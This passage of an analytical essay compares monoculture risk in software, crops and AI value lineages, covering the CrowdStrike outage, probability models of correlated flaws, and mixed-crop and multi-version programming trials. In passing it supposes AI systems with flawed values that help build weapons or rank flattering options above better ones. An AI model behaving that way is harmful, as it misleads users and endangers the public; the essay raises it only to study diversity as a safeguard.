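In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers, and a workshop of outside experts met to consider the risks. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell, wrote up the findings in a report, Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008). They followed it with an article, Birman and Schneider's *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), in which they argued that the conventional view of monocultures was oversimplified. Their analysis separates attacks by what they exploit:

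- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone has set up a machine. Uniformity helps against these, because experts can get one configuration right and lock it. If every machine is different, somebody will get one wrong.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself, as Slammer did. Uniformity makes these attacks worse, and diversity helps.
- Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and exploit the trust that its neighbours place in it. Diversity makes these attacks easier, because the intruder can begin with whichever kind of machine is weakest.

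Geer's group had written almost entirely about technology attacks. Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with its plan because the experts believed that attackers most often got in through configuration mistakes. They had no data on this, and said that the National Security Agency (NSA) probably did. The advice would be much weaker if configuration mistakes accounted for a smaller share of attacks than they believed. They also expected the benefit to fade, because attackers who could no longer exploit bad configurations would start looking for errors in the software that all the machines shared. The Air Force would then need a defence against technology attacks that didn't involve buying different products.

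They added that a successful standard is itself a kind of monoculture, because different products that follow it can all inherit its mistakes. This is the closest software parallel to several AI companies training their models toward one value specification.

### Artificial diversity

Birman and Schneider had in mind a defence called artificial diversity, which makes copies of one program differ in ways that matter to an attacker but not to the user. Many technology attacks feed a program more data than it has room for. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, where it can replace the address of the program's next instruction with the address of code useful for the attack. If every copy of the program has the same memory layout, an attacker can find the address of that code on one machine and use it on all of them.

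Address space randomisation gives each machine a different memory layout, so the address an attack relies on is usually wrong and the program crashes within a few instructions. Microsoft built this into Windows Vista, and Birman and Schneider urged the Air Force to move to Vista quickly because the older Windows XP lacked it. Other methods vary the codes for machine instructions or the way a program stores its values. Schneider and Lala (2009) wrote that such diversity makes it difficult for a single piece of malware to cause widespread damage in a monoculture.

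Randomisation gives only probabilistic protection, and an attacker who learns the secret layout, perhaps from the memory record of a crashed program, can bypass it. *N-Variant Systems* avoids relying on secrets by building variants of a program so that an attack of a given type cannot succeed against all of them. A bigger limitation of randomisation is that a foiled attack still crashes the program, which is a good tradeoff for someone protecting secrets but a poor one for an air force that needs its software running in combat.

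Artificial diversity also deliberately leaves the program's intended behaviour unchanged, so if the designers asked for the wrong behaviour, every randomised copy will produce it. A flaw in an AI system's values is more like such a design mistake than like a memory error.

### The CrowdStrike failure

One of the largest software failures on record involved no attacker. It began with Falcon, a security program that CrowdStrike sells to companies to detect intruders on their computers. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe the whole machine and start before most malware does. A fault in the kernel can stop the machine, whereas a fault in an ordinary program usually stops only that program. CrowdStrike releases new versions of Falcon and sends out small files of detection rules between releases.

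CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of rule introduced in February 2024. The rule's definition had 21 fields, but the code that fed data to it supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because the test cases and every rule of this type until July had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so Falcon never tried to read one there. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that needed a real value in that field. The software that checked new rules approved it because it was written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. Falcon then tried to read a value past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

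Customers' machines had carried this flaw for about five months, and four earlier rule files had caused no trouble. Similarly, Texas cytoplasm did little harm in American fields until race T arrived. But race T took a growing season to cross the country, whereas CrowdStrike sent the file that triggered the flaw to its customers almost simultaneously. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file had affected about 8.5 million machines by then. That is about fifteen times the combined counts for Code Red, Slammer, Blaster and Witty, although most of those counts are minimums.

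This was a common-cause failure because no machine passed the fault to another, whereas the worms were cascades that spread from machine to machine. Randomised memory layouts couldn't have helped, since they turn attacks into crashes, and in this case the crashes themselves caused the damage.

A staged release would have helped. CrowdStrike already tested new versions of Falcon on its own machines and then with early adopters before general release, but it did not do this for rule files. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind, but this did not apply to rule files, so even those customers received the faulty one. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for rule files and given customers some control over when they arrive.

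Mac and Linux machines did not crash because the file was only for the Windows version of Falcon. Windows machines without Falcon had neither the flaw nor the file that triggered it. Some Windows machines with Falcon also kept running, because they were offline during the 78 minutes or ran a version too old to contain the flaw. Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed, and at first staff had to repair them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to be back online.

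Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The figure is rough, since Parametrix sells insurance against outages and used its own model. Parametrix counted 124 companies as affected, including all six airlines. In the breakdown in the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, health care lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by finance at $1.15 billion and airlines at $0.86 billion. Software companies suffered less because they mostly run Linux on their cloud machines. Parametrix considered this lucky because so many other businesses depend on them.

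The 8.5 million machines that crashed were less than 1% of all Windows machines, so anyone looking for a monoculture by market share would have missed it. But Fortune (2024) reported that nearly 60% of the Fortune 500 were CrowdStrike customers. Many of them ran Falcon on machines that provided critical services. The 50% cap that Geer's group proposed might have reduced the damage, because only Windows machines crashed and airlines would have had to run half their computers on another operating system. But a 50% cap on any security product's share of the world's computers would not have affected CrowdStrike.

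### The outages of November 2026

A run of outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 looked to many people like another mass failure. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story, listed them with the explanations that the organisations gave:

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365, including email | A server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
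| 13 November | US air traffic, for over four hours | A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | An internal NSA network for classified information | Problems during routine maintenance |

United Airlines and the hotel chain Marriott also had outages that week. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the disruptions were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Someone did break into an unclassified CIA system, apparently in a separate incident.

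Failures that occur close together need not share a cause. In July 2024 millions of machines crashed within hours of receiving the same file, the crash records pointed to the same driver, and machines without Falcon kept working. The November outages were spread over a week and affected different systems in different ways. Outages are also common enough that several can easily fall in the same week by chance. Parametrix monitors about 6,000 technology companies, and about 300 of them report an interruption on an ordinary working day. Journalists are also more likely to report a sign-in problem at a hotel chain after several well-known companies have had outages in the same week. However, most of the explanations for the November outages are brief and come from the affected organisations, so investigators could still find a component that some of the systems shared.

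The best candidate for a common cause is the rush to install security patches. In October the authorities had issued an alert about flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after this alert had left some systems unable to restart, and that this had happened at the NSA. If the same rush also caused other outages, then they all resulted from one warning that made many organisations change their systems at once. But Clayton attributed only the NSA's outage to the patching, and Microsoft had begun installing its defective network fix in the summer, before the alert.

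## Probability models of shared and separate flaws

The histories of crops and software show that uniform populations can fail together, but not how much safer a mixed population would have been. Probability models can be used to calculate this for an invented case with known probabilities. The result is only as reliable as those probabilities, but working through it shows what someone has to believe to prefer one lineage or several.

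### One lineage or ten

Suppose the world runs 1,000 AI systems and each value lineage has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If all 1,000 systems share one lineage, there is a 10% chance that all of them are flawed and a 90% chance that none are. The expected number of flawed systems is 100.

Now suppose ten lineages have 100 systems each and their flaws are independent, meaning that a flaw in one lineage does not change the probability of a flaw in another. Each lineage adds 10 to the expected number of flawed systems, so the total is again 100. The expected total would be the same if the flaws were not independent, because it is always the sum of the expectations for each lineage.

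Sharing a flaw doesn't change the average number of flawed systems, but it makes the actual number likely to be further from that average. With one lineage, the number of flawed systems is either 0 or 1,000. With ten lineages, it is 0, 100 or 200 about 93% of the time. The table gives the chance that the proportion of flawed systems reaches various levels.

| Share of systems flawed | One lineage | Ten independent lineages |
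|---|---|---|
| Any | 10% | 65% |
| At least 20% | 10% | 26% |
| At least 30% | 10% | 7% |
| At least 50% | 10% | 0.16% |
| All | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

### How many failures a disaster takes

If a disaster happens only when at least half of all systems are flawed, perhaps because sound systems could otherwise take over the work of flawed ones, ten lineages are about sixty times safer than one. But one flawed lineage might be enough to cause a disaster, for example if the flaw leads a system to help someone build a weapon. Ten lineages are then much more dangerous than one, because the chance that all ten are sound is only 0.9^10, or 35%. Some arguments for having few AI projects assume this second case.

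Ten lineages are safer than one if a disaster requires 30% of systems to be flawed, but more dangerous if it requires only 20%. A small amount of diversity can also be worse than none. With two equal lineages, a flaw in either one affects half of all systems, so the chance of reaching a 50% threshold rises to 19%. With three equal lineages, at least two must be flawed, and the chance drops to 2.8%.

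Many harms have no sharp threshold. If harm is proportional to the number of flawed systems, the number of lineages does not affect the expected harm. If harm grows with the square of that number, so that twice as many failures do four times the damage, having ten lineages instead of one reduces the expected harm by about four fifths. If the first few failures do most of the damage, having ten lineages increases the expected harm. The harm from food losses probably grows disproportionately, since Americans barely noticed losing 15% of their maize in 1970 but could not have ignored losing all of it.

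Bank regulators face a version of this problem. A bank lowers its own risk of failure by spreading its money over many assets, but banks that diversify in similar ways end up owning much the same things. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* describes how, if a regulator gives extra weight to avoiding several failures at once, the assets each bank prefers are not the ones that best protect the system.

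The comparison so far assumes that developers would make each of ten lineages as carefully as they would make a single one. They might not if they had to divide the same number of safety researchers among the ten. Even if each lineage were considerably more likely to be flawed, diversity could still reduce the chance of reaching the 50% threshold. If the chance of a flaw doubled to 20% for each of the ten lineages, the chance that at least half were flawed would be 3.3%, still well below the 10% for a single lineage. The advantage would disappear when each lineage had about a 27% chance of a flaw. By then, the average number of flawed systems would also have nearly tripled.

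### A cause that reaches every lineage

Assuming that flaws are independent is optimistic, because developers of separate lineages may use the same data or copy the same method. Suppose that a common cause accounts for 30% of each lineage's 10% chance of being flawed. The common cause then has a 3% chance of making all ten lineages flawed, and each lineage has a further chance of roughly 7% of acquiring a flaw separately.

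The chance that at least half of all systems are flawed is now about 3%, nearly twenty times higher than with independent lineages. Almost all of this chance comes from the common cause. Adding lineages makes it less likely that separate flaws will reach half of all systems, but it doesn't affect the common cause, so the chance stays at about 3% with ten lineages or ten thousand. Halving the probability of the common cause would roughly halve that chance.

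The common cause also reduces the chance that at least one lineage is flawed, from 65% to 54%, because flaws now occur together more often. Someone who thinks one flawed lineage is enough to cause a disaster therefore has a reason to prefer lineages that share weaknesses.

Engineers call this the beta-factor model, and the 30% is its beta. They have studied common cause failures for decades because a common cause can disable backup equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling these failures to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. The model assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a PTC software manual. A real common cause may affect only some of the components. If a bad dataset spoiled only four of the ten lineages, it would not reach the 50%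 threshold by itself.

Such a cause could arise from a gap in shared training data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study the chance that several models all get the same case wrong. If each of k models learns from its own independent data and has a chance q of error on that case, the chance that all of them are wrong is q^k, which shrinks quickly as k grows. But if the models share one dataset and it contains nobody from some rare group, they may all make the same mistake about that group, however accurate they are otherwise. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 500 has a 0.7% chance. Retraining on the same data with different random settings helps with errors that depend on those settings, but it doesn't add the missing people to the data.

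### The effective number of lineages

Statisticians often summarise this kind of overlap by asking how many independent lineages would be worth as much as the related ones. If there are n lineages and every pair has the same correlation r, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The n lineages count as n when their correlation r is 0 and as one when r is 1. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, uses the formula to show that the effective number approaches 1/r as n increases and never exceeds it.

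In the common-cause example, the chance that two lineages are both flawed is about 3.5%, compared with 1% if they were independent. This gives a correlation of 0.28. Ten lineages therefore count as about 2.9 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that number above 3.6. Real AI models can be even more correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

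The effective number describes the spread of outcomes around the average, and it can be badly misleading about the worst case. Three independent lineages would all be flawed one time in a thousand. The ten lineages with the common cause have an effective number slightly below three, yet they are all flawed 3% of the time, thirty times as often. A direct estimate of the chance that all lineages are flawed is more useful to anyone worried mainly about that case.

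### Separate programmers, similar mistakes

Lineages can also fail together when they have nothing in common except a difficult problem. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They analysed a method in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a computer takes the majority answer. The programs can fail together even when the teams work independently, although engineers had hoped they would fail independently.

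Eckhardt and Lee's model starts with all the programs that programmers might write for the job. The intensity of an input is the proportion of these programs that would give the wrong answer on it. If a customer picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on a given input is the square of its intensity. Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of these squares, which equals the square of the average intensity plus the variance of the intensity.

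The programs would fail independently if every input were equally difficult, because the variance would then be zero. When some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never spoke to each other. Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone chooses the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected from independent coins.

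The effect is only one percentage point for the coins, but it can matter far more for reliable software. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a program fails on two inputs in 10,000 on average, and no program fails on about 99% of inputs. If failures were independent, five programs would be enough to bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion, but because inputs vary in difficulty, it takes seventeen.

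Extra programs do harm on any input that more than half of programmers would get wrong, because a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. These inputs limit how far voting can reduce the failure rate. In one case, the rate never fell below five in a million, however many programs voted. In another, seven programs worked best, and adding more made the system slightly worse. In the most extreme case, where 60% of programs failed on a small set of inputs and none failed on any others, a single program was more reliable than any larger group.

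The same arithmetic applies to the ten AI lineages, because nobody knows how hard it is to give an AI system sound values. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is easy and no lineage is flawed, and a 50% chance that it is fairly hard and each lineage has a 20% chance of a flaw. Each lineage's overall chance of a flaw is still 10%, but the chance that at least half of the ten are flawed is now 1.6%, ten times as high as before. Now suppose there is a one-in-six chance that it is very hard and each lineage has a 60% chance of a flaw, and that otherwise no lineage is flawed. Each lineage's overall chance is again 10%, but the chance that at least half are flawed is 14%, which is worse than the 10% risk with a single lineage. The case for diversity at the 50% threshold therefore depends on the problem not being so hard that most developers fail.

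Eckhardt and Lee assumed that programs are a random sample from a fixed population, that inputs arrive at random with fixed frequencies, and that the vote-counting never fails. They used hypothetical intensity figures because nobody had measured any, and they called for data. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini wrote in their 2001 review, *Modeling software design diversity*, that researchers agreed that writing programs separately improves reliability but did not agree on how much.

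Requiring teams to work differently can protect against shared failures more than keeping them apart does. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to teams that use different development methods, and finds that this reduces the chance of simultaneous failure, because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. Two AI companies that never communicate but use the same training method are like Eckhardt and Lee's programmers, so a different method might add more protection than a third company using the existing method.

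### Why growers plant too much of one crop

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a customer decides how many programs to buy, whereas the number of crop varieties planted worldwide depends on the separate choices of many farmers. Weitzman (2000), in *Economic Profitability Versus Ecological Entropy*, argues that farmers choosing for themselves will plant too few varieties.

In Weitzman's model, a crop occupies B plots and S strains of disease attack it. Each strain has a tiny chance, e, of destroying any given plot. A plot survives all the strains with probability (1 − e)^S, so the chance of losing the whole crop is

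[1 − (1 − e)^S]^B.

If the number of strains is fixed, planting more of the crop makes total loss less likely, because more plots have to fail. But Weitzman assumes that a more widespread crop eventually gives rise to more strains. He borrows the rule from ecology, where larger islands have more species. Under this rule, S equals a constant multiplied by B^z, and z is usually between 0.24 and 0.34 for islands.

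With this rule, a crop is almost certain to die out in the long run if it is extremely rare or extremely common. It is quite safe across a wide range in between. When e is small, the danger begins abruptly at the upper end of that range, so growers could approach that point for years without any sign of trouble.

A farmer who plants another acre of the most profitable crop keeps the profit from that acre, but everyone who grows the crop shares the slightly higher risk of a new disease. Each farmer therefore has little reason to consider that risk, so even well-informed, careful farmers would plant more of the crop than is best for the group.

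Weitzman shows that the best division of land maximises profit plus a weight times the entropy of the crops' shares. Entropy is −Σ q ln q, where q is each crop's share of the total. It is zero if one crop has all the land and highest if every crop has the same amount. The weight represents how much society values security compared with profit. If one crop's profit margin exceeds another's by this weight, it should get about 2.7 times as much land. No crop's share falls to zero, however unprofitable it is. Weitzman considered his most lasting conclusion to be that keeping small amounts of many varieties is cheap insurance. This is also the reason for having reserve lines.

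The model's serious weakness as a description of monoculture is that it assumes plots of the same crop fail independently, so a large crop is lost only when disease destroys every plot separately. But Texas cytoplasm was dangerous because a single strain of disease could attack nearly every field that had it. Weitzman acknowledged that real failures are not independent and thought the overall picture would still hold, but he didn't prove it. Correlated failures would probably strengthen his case against very large crops, since they remove the protection his formula gives a crop for being grown on many plots. He also admitted that applying the island rule to world agriculture was a "leap of faith", and he expected the danger to appear as a gradual rise in spending on crop protection rather than a sudden collapse.

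The model's treatment of new diseases fits only some flaws in AI systems. A widely used AI system attracts more people who look for ways to exploit it, much as a widespread crop supports more strains of disease. But if training has given the system a bad disposition, that disposition is there regardless of how many people use it. The part about incentives fits better, since a company that adopts the most popular system rarely compensates others for the risk this adds.

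### A better algorithm that leaves the group worse off

In Weitzman's model, farmers lose when a disease arrives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that uniformity can make a group worse off even if nothing unusual happens.

They imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The two evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate than either, but it gives both firms the same ranking. Under two conditions, there is always some such algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does. Yet the people they hire would be better on average if both firms used their own evaluators.

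If both firms use the same algorithm to rank candidates, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own evaluator, it would often get its first choice, because the other firm would have picked someone else. It will give up this advantage if the algorithm is accurate enough. But a firm with a more accurate ranking is also more likely to take the best candidate before its rival can choose, and it has no reason to consider the rival's loss. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm, and each loses more from the other's adoption than it gains from its own.

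The proof requires that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. It also requires that the firm choosing second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They don't hold in every model. In one well-known alternative, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with fifteen candidates, a firm does better using its rival's ranking than using an independent one of equal accuracy.

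The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked cases are small. With two firms and three candidates, the firms do about 4% worse when they share an algorithm. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result drops from 0.552 to 0.551. These figures illustrate the theorem and are not estimates of losses in real hiring.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the damage is limited, because for any number of firms and sources of advice, the best arrangement is worth at most twice as much as one in which no firm can gain by switching its source. The proof compares the candidates hired in the two arrangements. If firms choosing earlier have taken candidates worth half the value of the best arrangement, the group has at least half of that value. Otherwise, enough good candidates are left that firms would gain by switching to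 the advice they would use in the best arrangement, unless they were already doing at least half as well as they would there.

They call this result reassuring, but it still allows the firms to lose half the value. It also assumes that each source of advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If sources can violate this assumption badly enough, there is no limit on the loss. A shared flaw in values could violate it, for instance by making a model consistently rank a worse option that flatters the user above a better one. The theorem therefore offers some reassurance about sharing imprecise advice, but very little about sharing biased advice.

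Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that the earlier model assumes independent errors, whereas human evaluators share biases and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. They add that one shared algorithm could average the estimates of many separate ones. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm made the best selections, the separate algorithms did nearly as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse. This is a good reply in principle, but someone still has to produce the separate estimates, which Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge may be too expensive.

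The hiring result also depends on firms competing for candidates whom only one firm can hire. Two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model don't take each other's patients by doing so, and the mechanism gives no reason to expect them to do worse. For AI more generally, the result still implies that the popularity of a shared model is only weak evidence that sharing it is good for the group.

### Unequal shares, spreading and repair

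The ten lineages in the worked example are the same size, but real market shares are rarely equal. Suppose one lineage has 55% of all systems and the other nine have 5% each. The nine small lineages together have only 45%, so at least half of all systems are flawed exactly when the largest lineage is flawed. The chance of that is 10%, the same as if the other nine didn't exist. Weitzman's model allows for unequal shares, but by his entropy measure this world is equivalent to about five equal lineages, which greatly overstates its protection at the 50% threshold. Eckhardt and Lee give every program one vote, and Kleinberg and Raghavan give every firm one hire, so neither model can represent a dominant supplier.

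None of the three models includes failures that spread from one system to another. Weitzman rules this out by scattering each crop's plots so that neighbouring fields grow different crops. If failures can spread, the conclusion of the worked example can reverse. In the extreme case, any flawed lineage corrupts all the others, perhaps because developers train their models on each other's outputs. Ten lineages would then have a 65% chance of all failing, compared with 10% for a single lineage.

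Research on banks suggests that the danger can also rise suddenly. The simulation study *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk* found that connections between banks help them share risk but also spread failures, and that within a critical range a few extra links can greatly increase the number of defaults. It mentions a real network with only 3% of the possible links, in which a failure starting at any bank could reach nearly all the others.

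The worked example also treats a flaw as permanent. If developers can find and repair flaws, a single lineage has an advantage. The average number of flawed systems is the same either way, but a single lineage has 0.1 flaws to find on average, while ten independent lineages have one in total. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm determines every outcome than when outcomes depend on many algorithms. With several lineages, people who use a flawed one can switch to a sound one, if there is one, while they wait for the repair. Which advantage is larger depends on how quickly developers notice a flaw, how long they take to fix it and how much damage it does in the meantime.

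## Controlled trials of mixed crops and multi-version programs

The probabilities in the ten-lineage example were invented, but experiments can show how much diversity helps in practice. Plant pathologists have compared mixed fields with uniform ones, and software engineers have run separately written programs on the same inputs and counted how often they failed together.

### Rice in Yunnan

Farmers in Yunnan, in south-western China, grow sticky (glutinous) rice, which sells for a high price but is very susceptible to a fungal disease called blast. In a study published in *Nature* in 2000, Youyong Zhu and colleagues had farmers plant it among rows of hybrid rice. The hybrids resisted blast better than the glutinous varieties and were susceptible to different strains of the fungus.

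*Use of Multiline Cultivars and Cultivar Mixtures for Disease Management* (Mundt, 2002), a review by one of Zhu's co-authors, reports that the trial's mixtures covered 812 hectares of adjoining fields in five townships in 1998 and 3,342 hectares in ten townships in 1999. Each township also had small plots of the same varieties grown separately. Blast on the glutinous rice was 94% less severe in the mixtures than in those plots, and each glutinous plant yielded 89% more grain on average. Total rice production rose by much less because glutinous plants took up only a small part of each mixed field. ECHO, an agricultural development organisation, reports that farmers had stopped using fungicides by the end of the trial. By 2001 farmers were using the method on 100,000 hectares.

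The size of the trial made the comparison more reliable. In a small experiment, spores from the diseased uniform plots blow into neighboring mixed plots and can hide the benefit of mixing. In Yunnan, the uniform plots took up too little of the land to have this effect. The trial may have understated the benefit, because the uniform plots of glutinous rice were surrounded by healthier fields than they would have been in a district that grew only glutinous rice.

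The extra grain is a less reliable measure of disease control. ECHO notes that the glutinous plants, which are taller than the hybrids, may also have received more light in the mixtures. Rice Today, a magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, reports that Sichuan province tried the method on more than 3,000 hectares in 2001. A drought kept blast low that year, but mixed fields still produced 0.5 to 1 tonne per hectare more than hybrid rice alone. A rainstorm there flattened the glutinous rice that farmers had planted alone, but not the glutinous rice in mixtures.

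### How mixing slows a disease

In Wolfe's booklet *Variety Mixtures in Theory and Practice* (2024), C. Lannou and C. Pope explain three ways that mixing varieties reduces disease. A susceptible plant has fewer susceptible neighbours, so more of its spores land where they can't grow. The resistant plants also block some of the spores. Finally, a spore that can't infect a plant may still trigger its defences, which then protect it against spores that could. In experiments, this last effect, called induced resistance, accounted for 20% to 40% of the reduction in disease. For barley mildew, the American Phytopathological Society reports that the most important mechanism was the greater distance between plants of the same type.

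These effects are small in one generation of spores but multiply over several. Mundt describes a model of a field where half the plants are immune. Compared with plants in a uniform field, the susceptible plants have 50% as much disease after one generation, 25% after two and 12.5% after three. The advantage shrinks when an epidemic is so severe that the fungus starts to run out of healthy tissue. In a trial of stem rust on wheat, the simple model predicted a 75% reduction in disease, while a version that accounted for the limited supply of healthy tissue predicted 26%, close to the actual result.

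All of this slows a cascade. Apart from induced resistance, mixing protects a susceptible plant only by making the disease less likely to reach it. A mixture of AI systems would limit how many have a given flaw, just as the immune half of a field stays healthy. But the 94% reduction in Yunnan was an additional benefit to the susceptible plants, and mixing AI systems would give no equivalent benefit against a flaw that doesn't spread between them.

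### Barley in East Germany

In the early 1980s, about half of East Germany's barley fields had severe powdery mildew, and Western fungicides were expensive. The government introduced mixtures of barley varieties nationwide. Mundt reports that by 1990 farmers were growing them on 92% of barley fields, or 360,000 hectares. The share of fields with severe mildew had fallen to 10%, and farmers were spraying about a third as many fields as before. The programme was not a randomised trial, but neighbouring countries that didn't use mixtures had no similar decline, so a run of years unfavourable to mildew is an unlikely explanation.

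Wolfe found that many of the varieties had the same resistance genes, so the mixtures were less diverse than they looked. The booklet uses the term "resistance monoculture" for fields of different varieties that are all the same to a particular pathogen. American maize had the same problem in 1970. The East German mixtures still worked, perhaps partly because the varieties differed in other genes. In an experiment that Mundt cites, Wolfe and colleagues compared barley mixtures with the same and with different resistance genes, and estimated that differences in the plants' other genes reduced mildew by a further 33%.

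When Danish regulators first allowed companies to sell barley mixtures in 1979, they required each mixture to contain at least four varieties with at least three different sources of mildew resistance. In more than 230 Danish trials over the next twelve years, unsprayed mixtures yielded 3% more on average than the same varieties grown separately. The gain later declined, probably because the newer varieties' resistance genes still worked and there was less disease to prevent.

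### Average effects, and where mixing fails

The most recent pooled analysis, *Rice blast control drives yield benefits from variety mixture in rice* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), combined 1,255 observations from 38 publications and found that mixing varieties reduced the odds of rice blast by 68% on average. The odds are the ratio of diseased to healthy plants, so if half the plants in a uniform field were diseased, a 68% reduction would leave about a quarter diseased. The reduction was 80% for susceptible glutinous varieties and 34% for the more resistant hybrids.

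Across 103 field studies of twelve crops, mixtures had 24% less disease and yielded 3.8% more, on average, than the average of their component varieties. Rice yields rose more than those of most crops, by 16.1%, while barley yields rose only 0.9% and sorghum yields did not rise. In about a third of the individual comparisons, the mixture had no yield advantage. A farmer who knew which variety would do best next season might do better by planting only that one, but Wolfe argues for mixing because farmers can't know this in advance.

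Mixing works badly in several situations:

- **One strain can attack every variety.** The James Hutton Institute's *Cereal variety mixtures* explains that mixing may slow such an epidemic a little at first, but the mixture then favours the strains that can overcome all of its resistance genes.
- **Most of the disease comes from outside.** In one region of Ecuador, farmers grow potatoes all year round, and spores from surrounding fields apparently hid any effect of mixing on late blight. Mixing worked better at a site farther from commercial potato fields.
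- **The varieties are only partly resistant.** Newton and Thomas (1993), in *The Interaction of Either an Effective or a Defeated Major Gene*, grew barley mixtures that included two partly resistant varieties. The mixtures yielded more than their components but had no less mildew, and in one trial they had significantly more.
- **The disease spreads in the wrong way.** In a model of cassava, *Optimizing crop varietal mixtures for viral disease management* finds that resistant plants can protect susceptible ones from brown streak disease but not from mosaic disease, although whiteflies carry both.

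Even for powdery mildew, a disease that mixing is well suited to control, reported reductions range from 4% to 89%. In *The genetic identity of neighboring plants in intraspecific mixtures modulates disease susceptibility*, Pélissier, Ballini and colleagues (2023) call the effect of mixing on pests highly variable and often unpredictable in the field. Mundt also warns that researchers are less likely to publish trials in which mixing had no effect, so the averages may be too high.

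### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The voting method that Eckhardt and Lee analysed is called N-version programming, and it was already in use by the mid-1980s. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. But nobody had properly tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson published the first experiment designed to do so in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

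They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to check radar reflections against fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To be accepted, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, because a single set would have removed the same mistakes from all of them.

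Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of inputs. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The last column of the table shows the number of joint failures expected under independence, calculated from the programs' individual failure rates.

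| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.5 |
| 4 or more | 361 | 0.001 |

Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. The total number of joint failures was about 100 standard deviations above the number expected if the programs failed independently. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

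Writing several versions still helped a great deal. One program picked at random failed on about 700 inputs per million. Based on the published counts, three programs picked at random would have lacked a correct majority on about 37 per million, a 19-fold improvement. If failures had been independent, that figure would have been about one per million, an improvement of more than 600-fold. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have overestimated the improvement by a factor of more than thirty.

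### Why separate programmers made the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Several students had to test whether three points lie on a straight line from the angle they form. If the points are on a line, the angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

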